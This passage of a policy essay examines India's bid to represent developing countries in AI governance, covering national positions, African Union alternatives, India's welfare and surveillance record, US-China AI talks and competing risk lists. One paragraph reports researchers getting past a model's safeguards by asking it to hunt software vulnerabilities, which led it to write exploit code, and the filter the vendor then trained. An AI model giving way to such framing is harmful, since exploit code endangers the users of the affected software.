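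Pakistan and Nigeria took positions between these two. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", by which a few countries or companies would control access. Nigeria's full speech, in Premium Times' *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), is milder than its line about paranoia, which sounds like Milei's position. The speech compares AI to a knife that can serve an assailant or a surgeon, attributes much of the anxiety to distrust between countries, and later lists cyberattacks among the dangers that no nation can keep out alone. Neither country's position rules out safety tests. A skilled drafter could probably write a paragraph on testing that both countries would accept, provided it also guaranteed access.

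Some of the conflicts involve India. Dar also backed a China-led initiative for AI cooperation, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), while India keeps China out of its own Global South meetings. Pakistan and India fought in May 2025, and it is hard to imagine Pakistan letting India speak for it. Minerals are a less obvious source of conflict. DR Congo and South Africa linked AI to the critical minerals they export, and South Africa wants to process more of them at home. India, by contrast, needs to buy such materials for the chip industry it is trying to build.

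Cai and Guan's conclusion fits the speeches better than their categories do. Türkiye is in the same category as India, but Erdoğan asked for a treaty while Jaishankar defended each nation's right to build its own models. Barbados is in the group that supposedly adopts other people's rules, but its prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the plainest demand to help write them. A few sentences from each speech are limited evidence, though. Nigeria gave AI two short paragraphs in a long address, and a government that takes a firm position in New York may be flexible once drafting starts.

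### African alternatives to an Indian lead

African governments can present a common position through the African Union. Its 2024 strategy connects AI to Agenda 2063, the Union's long-term development plan, and to education, health and agriculture. The strategy also calls for data and models suited to African languages, which research networks such as Masakhane have begun to build. The Union has a mandate that India lacks, because its members created it and endorsed its strategy, and it can take their position to the G20 directly.

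African states have held a joint position on Security Council reform since 2005, when they agreed the Ezulwini Consensus. It calls for at least two permanent African seats, with a veto for as long as the veto exists, and Nigeria repeated these demands in September 2026. This unity has not won them a seat, but India has assembled no comparable joint position on AI. Nigeria said in the same address that "the authority to speak for humanity carries an obligation to represent it". It was criticising the Security Council, but India's partners could make the same criticism of India.

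Safety testing is the weaker part of the African alternative. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in only 26.8% of the states they measured, and no dedicated AI safety institute on the continent. They proposed creating one, along with test suites in more than 25 African languages, an early-warning system, public education about AI and a yearly safety forum at the level of the African Union. They want policy to begin with the rights of those most exposed to harm, and think the Union should coordinate African voices.

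The 25 authors are researchers and practitioners, and their white paper commits no government to paying for an institute. Kenya still holds Africa's only seat in the international network of institutes, although the network admits regional bodies and the European Union is a member. South Africa's draft AI policy of April 2026 provided for a safety research institute, along with a council, a regulator and an ombudsman. According to Cai and Guan, the government withdrew the draft after readers found citations in it that an AI system had invented. They also doubt that South Africa had the money or staff for all these bodies.

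Cai and Guan argue more generally that, in regional organisations, the countries most in need of collective action are the least able to pay for it. India could help without leading by sharing test methods or computing time with an African institute, which would then decide for itself what counts as a failure in Amharic or Wolof. African governments would have more reason to accept this help than to accept India as their representative, because their own organisation would remain in charge.

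If the African Union took the lead, it would face some of the same problems as India. It has to reconcile more than fifty governments, and French-speaking Africa is much less visible in AI debates than English-speaking Africa. But a Senegalese official who thinks the Union has ignored Senegal can object inside it, whereas there is no comparable procedure for objecting to India.

### Governments and the people AI affects

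Two coalitions of campaign groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published a joint statement before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 (CIPESA, *Joint Statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026). They argue that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, while communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water and have no say in the result.

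A developing country's diplomat could accept much of what the coalitions want. They ask for a public computing facility, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, that researchers from poorer countries could use, and for global commitments to pay for locally led infrastructure. But they also want a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems that seriously threaten human rights, including remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. Police forces and armies are among the customers for these systems. The coalitions also want communities to have rights over how others use their data, whereas governments that talk about data sovereignty often mean state control.

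This conflict already exists. Segun and colleagues describe activists' fears about facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo, Zimbabwe, and in Uganda. Ugandan police said the cameras had helped them find and arrest more than 836 suspects. The people the cameras record are also part of the global majority, but a state speaking for that majority would be tempted to ignore them if it needed their governments' votes.

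Campaigners and governments also have different ideas of what AI governance is for. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes AI as primarily a development issue for the Global South. At the same meeting, five civil society coalitions asked states to treat governance as a matter of human rights, not only of development, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). Suppose a ministry uses AI to process welfare claims and reaches a million more people. A development official would probably call this a success, while a rights lawyer would want to know what happened to the families the software wrongly refused and whether they could appeal.

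The five coalitions complained that women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a part in the UN dialogue and that there were few chances to engage directly with governments. They also asked the organisers to help participants from the Global South get visas. Campaigners had made similar criticisms of the New Delhi summit in February. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, acknowledge that India gave civil society more room than earlier hosts had. It set up working groups, put outside groups' sessions on the official programme and let in the public. But the discussions had little connection to the decisions, and the organisers did not admit civil society on the day of Modi's speech. Hickok and colleagues add that the final declaration, which more than 90 countries signed, falls short on human rights and has no mechanism for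 tracking whether anyone keeps the voluntary commitments.

Hickok and her co-authors work for organisations that want a larger role at these meetings, so their general verdict is predictable. But the exclusion on the day of the speech is a specific fact, and it is awkward for a host that presented the summit as a forum for people earlier summits had overlooked.

The best reply to this objection is that campaign groups cannot replace governments. Only states can sign a treaty or compel a company to open its model to inspectors, and the campaigners themselves address their demands to states. Voters elected India's government but not the campaigners. If governments stayed silent until they represented everyone perfectly, companies and richer states would go on without them. This is a good argument for letting governments negotiate, but they should still show affected people what they plan to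 say. India could, for instance, ask organisations of ration-card holders to comment on a proposed test of welfare software before presenting it abroad.

### India's record at home

India asks others to judge AI by its effects on people, so it should expect the same scrutiny. Its record on welfare, policing and internet access is mixed, and reporters, courts and campaigners have documented it in some detail.

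Telangana, a southern state, used a system called Samagra Vedika to combine records from different departments and identify households that seemed too well off for subsidised food. In January 2024 an Al Jazeera investigation found that the state had cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019, and that thousands of families had lost theirs wrongly because of bad data or mistaken matches. In one case the system treated a poor family as car owners. The state said it had removed fraudulent claims and saved large sums. After the Supreme Court ordered field checks, officials found that about 7.5% of the cases they had reviewed were wrongful exclusions. The national government says nobody should lose food because of a technical failure. In 2017 it told the states not to refuse rations to people who lacked an Aadhaar number or whose fingerprints the system could not match.

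Indian police forces use facial recognition widely. After deadly riots in Delhi in 2020, the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that the police had identified more than 1,100 people with software that drew on voter and driving-licence records. Shah defended the software as impartial because it analyses only a person's face, not their faith or clothes, but his defence does not address the possibility of false matches. In 2022 the Delhi police told the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, that they treated a similarity score of 80% as a positive match. India's data protection act of 2023 offers limited protection against this use because it allows the central government to exempt its agencies on grounds such as security and public order.

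Internet shutdowns affect whether people can use the digital services that India recommends to other countries, although they are not an AI harm. Access Now, an international campaign group, counted 84 shutdowns in India in 2024, more than in any other democracy and one fewer than in military-ruled Myanmar. Officials say they suspend services to stop rumours and violence. Jaishankar defended the long shutdown in Kashmir in 2019 by asking how the government could cut off terrorists from their handlers while keeping everyone else online. In January 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that indefinite suspensions are unlawful and that the government must publish its shutdown orders.

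None of this shows that India's proposals on AI are wrong. A test for wrongful refusals is useful whoever designs it, and officials who had to recheck thousands of cancelled food cards may know more about such errors than researchers at a laboratory in California. The courts and the press also exposed the failures in Telangana, which would not have happened in every country that India hopes to represent. But the record weakens India's claim to moral authority, and it gives Indian negotiators a reason to focus their demands on foreign companies' models rather than on how governments use them.

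### A short list of demands

India's supporters can accept that developing countries disagree, because a spokesman needs them to agree only on a short list of demands. A trade union, for example, can represent members who vote for different parties but want the same pay rise.

Developing countries have already produced such a list. The Group of 77 (2026), a UN coalition of more than 130 developing countries that negotiates jointly with China, presented four priorities at the Global Dialogue in July:

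1. Permanent support for building capacity, including universities, research centres and regulators as well as training courses.
2. Voluntary financing to pay for it.
3. A Global Dialogue that puts governments in touch with partners and expertise as well as hearing their views.
4. Closer coordination between the UN's scientific panel, the dialogue and the other UN bodies that work on AI.

India, Pakistan and Nigeria all belong to the group. In its statement, the group also endorses human oversight and safeguards against bias, and insists that poorer countries will need practical help to implement them. The statement takes no position on slowing frontier AI, places no specific duties on AI companies and does not mention facial recognition. The members could agree because they left out the questions that would divide them two months later at the General Assembly.

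The statement is good evidence that a common position is possible, but Uruguay delivered it, not India, because the group's chair passes each year from one region to another. Cai and Guan class Uruguay among the countries that mostly adopt outside rules, and count about ten data centres there. This may have been an advantage, since few governments would suspect Uruguay of using the group to promote its own AI industry. The South Centre warned at the same meeting that a handful of large economies must not decide AI governance alone, and India has one of the world's five largest economies.

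If the Group of 77 already has a voice, India has to offer something that a chair that rotates every year cannot. It could keep the same experts on the subject for a decade, work out what shared computing would cost, and contribute some of the computing. The second priority on the list particularly needs this sort of help because its funding depends on voluntary contributions.

A short list answers the second objection less well, because protection from a government's own welfare software or police cameras is among the hardest demands to agree on. India could try to add one such protection, perhaps a requirement that public agencies publish the error rates of the AI systems they use to allocate benefits, but Indian states would then have to publish theirs.

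## The case that the owners of advanced AI set the rules

Sceptics of India's ambitions argue that even if every developing country supported the same demands, only the few companies and two governments that own the models, chips and capital could grant them. A country without these can make laws about how people use AI within its borders, but it cannot decide what a leading model is able to do, who may buy it or how thoroughly its developer tests it before release. Okolo and Raji describe the result as a cycle in which investment strengthens the leading states and firms in both technology and governance, and each advantage reinforces the other.

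### Who owns the models, chips and capital

The United States receives most of the world's private AI investment, and India very little. Stanford University's AI Index put India's total for 2024 at about $1.2 billion, roughly 1% of the American figure. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States also had about three-quarters of the computing capacity in the large AI clusters the group could identify, and China about 15%. These shares are approximate because the group's list covered only a fraction of the world's clusters and Chinese owners have reasons to hide theirs.

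The IndiaAI Mission had gathered about 38,000 specialised processors for shared use by the end of 2025, and in February 2026 the government promised another 20,000. The American company xAI had around 200,000 at a single site in Memphis in 2025. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training one leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, about the entire budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

India's share of the models on sale is also about 1%. Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) counted 257 AI models that customers anywhere could buy in August 2026, of which Indian developers had built two. The rest of the headline calls Indian AI the weakest too. The count is a poor guide to market share because it gives a model with millions of users the same weight as one that hardly anybody buys. The article's finding that American and Chinese models do almost all of the AI work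 that India needs done is more telling.

The IndiaAI Mission released two more home-grown models in November. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) reports that both developers used subsidised national compute. Soket Labs built EKA-1, an open model that covers English and all 22 of India's scheduled languages and handles mathematics, code and multi-step tasks. Soket's chief executive described the model as tailored to Indian banking, finance and cybersecurity. ZenteiQ built Dhīr, which comes in two small sizes, 2B and 5B. It can run on a mobile phone without an internet connection and answer questions from a user's own documents.

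Neither release makes India a rival to frontier AI companies, and Dhīr isn't meant to. But a ration office with a poor connection could keep using Dhīr whatever a foreign company or government decided. India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, welcomed the models as a gain in strategic autonomy, and he has a point when it comes to routine public work of that kind.

Patent ownership is a weak indicator of power over AI. China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, according to Okolo and Raji. But *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026), by an Indian columnist in Business Standard, lists Claude, GPT and Gemini as the frontier models, all American.

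### Control of access to models

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could cut off other countries' access to advanced AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes it as an escalation in the use of export controls.

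The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to look for software vulnerabilities. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic answered that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It then trained a filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and Commerce Department testers examined the safeguards. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that the government approved a set of American organisations for Mythos 5 on 26 June and that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. At that point, Anthropic was still discussing with the government when its international partners could have Mythos 5 again.

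Indian technology leaders saw no direct impact at first, but they described the order as a wake-up call for organisations that were coming to depend on foreign models, according to *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026). The Business Standard columnist concluded that India should build institutions to assess such models and decide when they are safe enough for Indian conditions. Such institutions would be useful, but they would not have helped in June, because Indian testers would have lost access like other foreign nationals.

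The episode also shows a limit to this kind of control. If Anthropic was right about Kimi, a determined attacker could have used a Chinese model for the same purpose, and so could a legitimate customer who had lost access to an American one. Chinese companies publish many of their models for download, and no government can recall a copy already on a server in Nairobi. Two competing owners give other countries an alternative, although it may be weaker and brings its own dependence.

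### Chips, company standards and European law

A government can also restrict the chips that other countries need to build or run models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that exempted 18 allies from limits on advanced AI chips and set caps for most other countries, including India. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, just before companies had to comply. India had no vote on either decision. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions on China again, this time covering data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. A country that hosts such a data centre must therefore follow American rules about the centre's customers, even if its own parliament has never discussed them.

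AI companies have adopted safety rules without government orders, and legislators have then used those rules as a template. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to the dangerous abilities it found in its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar frameworks, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to have one. By the end of 2025, California required the largest developers to publish such a framework, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models included the same commitment for companies that signed it.

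The companies' frameworks mostly concern severe dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They do not limit how often a model may wrongly reject a family's claim for food. Companies and rich governments have already chosen the categories, so a government that wants such a limit has to persuade others to add it to the existing template.

The European Union has a different kind of influence, because its rules spread through trade. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect". A company that wants European customers has to follow European law. If running two versions of a product costs more than running one, the company applies the European rules everywhere. It may then ask other governments to adopt them, so that its local competitors bear the same costs. Governments also copy EU laws because drafting their own takes time and expertise.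 Okolo and Raji note that many countries accepted the EU's data protection law as a model, and they see a similar effect from its AI Act. They cite critics who warn that the copied laws may not suit the norms or enforcement capacity of the countries that adopt them.

The effect may be weaker for AI than it was for privacy. Companies can change a model's settings in the EU or withhold it there, as Meta did with some of its new models in 2024. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Even so, the EU's influence is hard to explain if only ownership counts. The EU has few leading models and far less compute than the United States, but it has hundreds of millions of well-off customers and officials who can fine a company a share of its worldwide revenue. India has three times as many people as the EU but a much smaller economy, so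 most companies would lose less if it closed its market to them.

### The agreement between Washington and Beijing

In late September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and no other state took part. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI at a summit in May and decided to start talks between their governments, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal from the talks for a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

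China and the US held their first dialogue on AI as part of a trade negotiation. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry as placing it within the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, alongside tariff cuts. This is unpromising for other governments that want a say in AI safety, because they can ask to join a summit or a UN meeting but have no place in trade talks between two countries.

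Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published short descriptions of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical. Both governments promise a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange due in or by November. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, while the Chinese text still calls it AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the American document does not define an incident. Since the original proposal was about national security, the term would probably cover an AI agent that attacked a power grid but not software that wrongly took food rations from a million families.

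The American government also wanted to keep the talks from growing into anything larger. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that the United States had asked the G20 not to govern AI either. This agreement led Shrivastava of the IndiaAI Mission to demand a place for India in the consultation.

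Expectations for the November round were fairly high. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release. Other countries would find it hard to ignore a testing method that both AI powers used. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

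Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to Bessent's account in AsiaOne, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that no major operation should begin without them. This goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 understanding, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from a news aggregator, reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but Bessent's account is more specific, and he had travelled with Trump. Press reports from Shenzhen mention no separate session of the AI dialogue or shared method for testing models. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

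They also disagreed about how far such cooperation should go. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on its security risks. Other states would have little role under either approach.

The channel supports part of the sceptics' case. The two powers can settle a matter that affects every country without consulting the others, and the United States can make a global agreement nearly worthless by refusing to join. But so far they have produced only a promise to warn each other and an understanding about weapons. They have not written rules for testing or selling models, so they seem better at preventing rules than at making them. Other countries can still make their own rules, if they can get companies to comply.

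### What developing countries could withhold

Supporters of a larger role for developing countries reply that the owners of AI need these countries' customers, minerals, engineers and votes, as well as their land and power for data centres. These give a country bargaining power only if it could actually refuse to supply them and could bear the loss for longer than the owners could.

India has the largest market of any developing country outside China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week. The company had been giving Indians a free year of a paid plan, so it evidently wants them as users. India has banned a popular foreign product before. In June 2020, after a deadly clash on the Chinese border, it banned TikTok, which had around 200 million Indian users. Brazil has used the same power over market access to win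 compliance. Its Supreme Court blocked the social network X in August 2024, and within about six weeks X had obeyed the court's orders and paid its fines.

Blocking a leading AI model would hurt India more than banning TikTok did. TikTok users could move to Instagram or YouTube, but Indian software firms build products for foreign clients on American models, which their competitors abroad would keep using. The government could more credibly threaten not to buy AI systems for public agencies unless the seller published error rates in each official language. Ministries would lose some choice and perhaps some time, but ordinary users and software firms would lose nothing. Small countries can make the same threat, but a company may give up the sale.

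The most effective threat so far involved critical minerals, but it came from China. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the White House was still working more than a year later to get shipments back to "appropriate levels". China's strength comes from refining as much as from mining, and few other developing countries refine on that scale.

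The Democratic Republic of Congo mines roughly 70% of the world's cobalt. It suspended exports in February 2025 and introduced quotas that October, and the price more than doubled. So a poor country can withhold a mineral, but the Congolese government gave up months of export revenue to do it. Most cobalt goes into batteries, so another suspension would affect carmakers and phone companies well before AI developers. India cannot make this threat because it imports such materials.

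Malaysia, the Gulf states, Brazil and India all have land that companies want for data centres. A country can easily refuse permission before construction starts, and it mainly loses the investment, which goes elsewhere. When Singapore paused new data centres in 2019 because of the strain on land and electricity, developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia. India offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 in its February 2026 budget. A host would do better to attach conditions when it grants permission, such as reserving some computing time for local universities. It would still have little control over the chips inside, because the American restrictions of November apply to data centres abroad.

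Skilled workers are harder still to use as a threat. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, and India is among the largest sources of engineers for American technology companies. But India could keep its engineers at home only by restricting their right to leave, and it would then lose part of the roughly $135 billion that Indians abroad send back each year. The United States has the stronger threat. In September 2025 it imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the visa that many Indian engineers use. Workers with fewer options have even less leverage. When Remotasks, which hired Kenyans to label data for AI companies, stopped operating in Kenya in 2024, the workers had no comparable employer to turn to.

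Developing countries hold most of the votes at the UN and lose little by withholding them. Those votes matter less to the United States than they once did, because an administration that rejects global governance of AI does not need a majority for it. China has more use for them. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators credited these partnerships with pushing the United States into the September talks. That explanation flatters China, and the safety breaches at AI companies are a simpler one. But if American officials do worry about losing these countries to China, each country has some bargaining power, at least until it chooses a side.

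Public purchasing and conditions on data centres therefore look like the most usable of these tools. Both let a government ask for something specific in return for business that companies want, without having to harm its own economy. They are unlikely to make a developer delay a frontier model or hand it over for inspection, but they might well persuade companies to publish error rates or test models in more languages.

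### Acting together

Singapore's experience shows that one country's refusal often fails because a neighbour takes the business. If several countries set the same conditions, a company would have fewer places to go. That was roughly the idea behind the New Delhi summit's session on collective action, "International AI Safety Coordination: What Policymakers Need to Know". The session closed a series of discussions on the subject and brought together ministers, heads of international organisations and AI safety experts. According to NeGD, they looked for practical mechanisms that would serve public trust, fundamental rights and long-term stability. NeGD's short account includes no joint demand and no promise by any government to refuse anything. Weaker states have sometimes won concessions by acting together, for instance in negotiations over medicines and climate, but they had agreed on what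 they wanted.

Other proposals would unite middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China that have considerable resources. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that such countries should cooperate on AI to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 paper whose authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, suggests that they pool money, compute and researchers to develop their own advanced AI. After the American order in June, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said that France and India were exploring closer cooperation on AI (Kapoor, 2026, *National Security vs AI Access*). Finland and Norway's appeal, launched at the UN in September, is a looser coalition of the same kind.

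Middle powers control some products that are much harder to replace than a data-centre site. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea supplies much of their memory. But all three governments depend on the United States for their security, and the Netherlands has already restricted exports to China under American pressure. Restricting exports to the United States would be a large risk, and it is hard to imagine them taking it to improve AI test results in languages such as Hausa.

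India would bring customers, engineers and a large public sector to a coalition, and could gain access to models and chips that it cannot make. Poorer countries have less to offer and might not be invited. India could ask that any terms the coalition wins from companies, such as access for testers or prices for compute, also apply to those countries. Its partners would have to accept a slightly harder negotiation to benefit countries outside the coalition, and India would have to decide how much of its own bargaining power to use on their behalf.

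## Whether human-centric safety and frontier safety compete

Developing countries can probably get companies to publish error rates more easily than they can get them to delay a frontier model. How much this matters depends on which dangers these countries most need protection from. If safety for the global majority concerns welfare software more than pathogens, its governments could leave frontier models to the countries that build them. But a coalition that bargained only over error rates would neglect a good part of its people's safety if severe risks also threaten them.

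### What three documents count as a risk

The African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) sorts the main risks of AI into four groups:

- Environmental risks: carbon emissions, electronic waste, and data centres' use of fresh water in places that are already short of it.
- System-level risks: bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy.
- Structural risks: lost jobs, wider gaps between men and women, unequal access to AI, and threats to intellectual property.
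- Risks to African values: disinformation, hate speech, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, foreign influence and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

Okolo and Raji point out that the EU's AI Act instead ranks systems by risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The Act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk and sets legal requirements for all the others except minimal-risk ones. The African strategy is not binding, but its groups of risks show which harms the continent's governments had in mind.

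Researchers, rather than the government, have produced the most detailed Indian list. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) collects and groups examples of AI risks in Indian education and lending, many of which concern caste, religion and region. A lending model trained on upper-caste, urban borrowers treats their financial habits as signs of trustworthiness. Another has learned from earlier lenders' rejections of applicants with Muslim names. A model trained on monthly salaries treats a farmer's income as erratic because it arrives after the harvest, and some buy-now-pay-later services can mark whole districts of the Northeast as high-risk. Many Indians also use initials to hide their caste, so a full name can reveal it, a risk that a Western privacy checklist would overlook.

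Aggarwal and colleagues count a problem as part of AI safety if a new version of the AI could conceivably fix it. This includes caste bias, as well as malicious deepfakes, since better safeguards could have stopped the model from making them. It excludes a weapon that hits its intended target and disruption of the labour market, although unemployment still appears in their table of risks. They also count missed benefits as a risk, for example when a farming tool helps large landowners but smallholders lack the connection to use it. Their list doesn't show how often any of this happens, because India has too few documented cases, as they acknowledge, and some of the entries are invented scenarios.

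The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), commissioned by governments after the Bletchley summit, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects on work and human autonomy. It leaves out bias, the environment, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

| Harm | African strategy | Indian taxonomy | International report, 2026 |
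|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes | Yes, including caste, religion and region | Dropped since 2025 |
| Privacy | Yes | Yes | Dropped since 2025 |
| Environmental damage | Yes | Yes | Dropped since 2025 |
| Lost work | Yes | Listed, but outside its definition | Yes |
| Unequal access to AI | Yes | Yes, as missed benefits | Noted, but not as a risk category |
| Disinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Mainly attacks on AI systems and their data | Yes |
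| Biological weapons | Not among its main risks | One entry | Yes |
| Loss of human control | Only a mention of "existential risks" | No entry | Yes |

The African and Indian lists put much more weight on bias and access, and caste has no equivalent in the usual Western lists. But both also include frontier risks. The African strategy has a separate section on safety and security, which warns about cyberattacks and about AI in critical infrastructure and armed forces. In one of its examples, an AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side raises its alert level, and the other side does the same. The strategy also asks the African Union's Commission to lead the continent's part in debates on "future planetary and existential risks". The Indian taxonomy includes the risk of a model giving non-experts instructions for making harmful biological compounds.

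Ideas have also moved between the camps. The African strategy took its list of security threats from a British government paper. India, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Indonesia all nominated experts to advise on the international report. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword both that safety in the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and that tests and thresholds for dangerous capabilities are practical ways to reduce severe failures. The global majority's idea of safety therefore has distinctive priorities and includes some distinctive harms, but it also covers frontier risks.

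### A worry of rich countries

Some people in developing countries think even this much attention to AI's dangers is premature. Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian businessman, said in 2025 that Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) quotes both remarks and discusses the idea that safety is a luxury good, which a country starts to buy once it has met more basic needs.

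Iluobe and Selvan read and scored 35 public statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of the Union and 13 countries. Every strategy strongly emphasised development, but six of the 13 national ones, including Egypt's and Senegal's, paid little attention to safety. Governments that discussed safety mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They said little about the concentration of power in a few companies or the dangers of more capable models, though Morocco went further than the others. The scores rest on the two researchers' judgement, and a government's score could vary by setting. Ethiopia's written strategy, for example, scored fairly well on safety, while its leaders' speeches scored badly.

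The argument that frontier safety diverts resources is strongest where skilled people are scarce. A health ministry with two AI specialists might reasonably have them examine a faulty diagnostic tool before they study loss of control. Imported methods can also take up specialists' time without helping much. *Contextualising AI governance frameworks for the Global Majority* (Subramanian, Dash and Yadav, 2026) reports that speakers at a discussion in India before the New Delhi summit complained that risk frameworks assume mature institutions, and that people often develop safety benchmarks in isolation and then impose them everywhere. Segun and colleagues fear that influential states' focus on technical questions will push AI's social and economic effects out of global governance.

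Three of the four subjects the international report dropped are central to the African strategy, which gives this fear some support. Bengio says the report narrowed its scope because frontier risks are especially uncertain, which makes careful analysis of them especially useful, and because the UN's scientific panel on AI can cover wider concerns. This division of labour is sensible if the UN panel gets comparable expertise and attention.

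There is less evidence that money has moved from one agenda to the other. Britain gave its AI taskforce £100 million from its own budget, and it is very unlikely that the government would otherwise have spent the money on Indian ration software. Diversion is more plausible within foundations, aid agencies and small ministries, where one budget may have to cover both kinds of work.

Iluobe and Selvan reject the luxury argument for two reasons. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and lost jobs already affect Africans, so safety cannot wait until countries are richer. They also think the conflict between safety and innovation is largely artificial, partly because technology companies influence governments' priorities. The argument from present harms is a good reply to anyone who would postpone safety altogether. It is a weaker case for frontier safety, because a government could accept it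 and spend its whole safety budget on countering disinformation and misuse of surveillance.

Other writers in developing countries put frontier risk first. The India Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and India's Industrial Strategy* (2026), an essay by Chiranjib Sen of BML Munjal University, calls "superintelligent" models, developed without adequate regard for safety, the biggest threat and unemployment the most immediate one. Sen recommends that India slow AI adoption to a speed at which it can manage the job losses, and that it use its BRICS presidency to promote an international body, including China and the United States, that would set rules for AI companies. His case about superintelligence relies on warnings from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, so it adds no independent evidence of the danger. But it shows that someone whose main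 subject is Indian jobs and development can take that danger seriously.

Speakers at the discussion before the summit took a similar position to Sen's. They wanted local and rights-based rules, but they also asked for shared safety thresholds, cross-border incident reporting and international red lines.

### What surveys show about public worry

In surveys, people in rich countries are broadly more anxious about AI than people elsewhere, with some large exceptions. This is the pattern we would expect if frontier risk were a rich-country worry.

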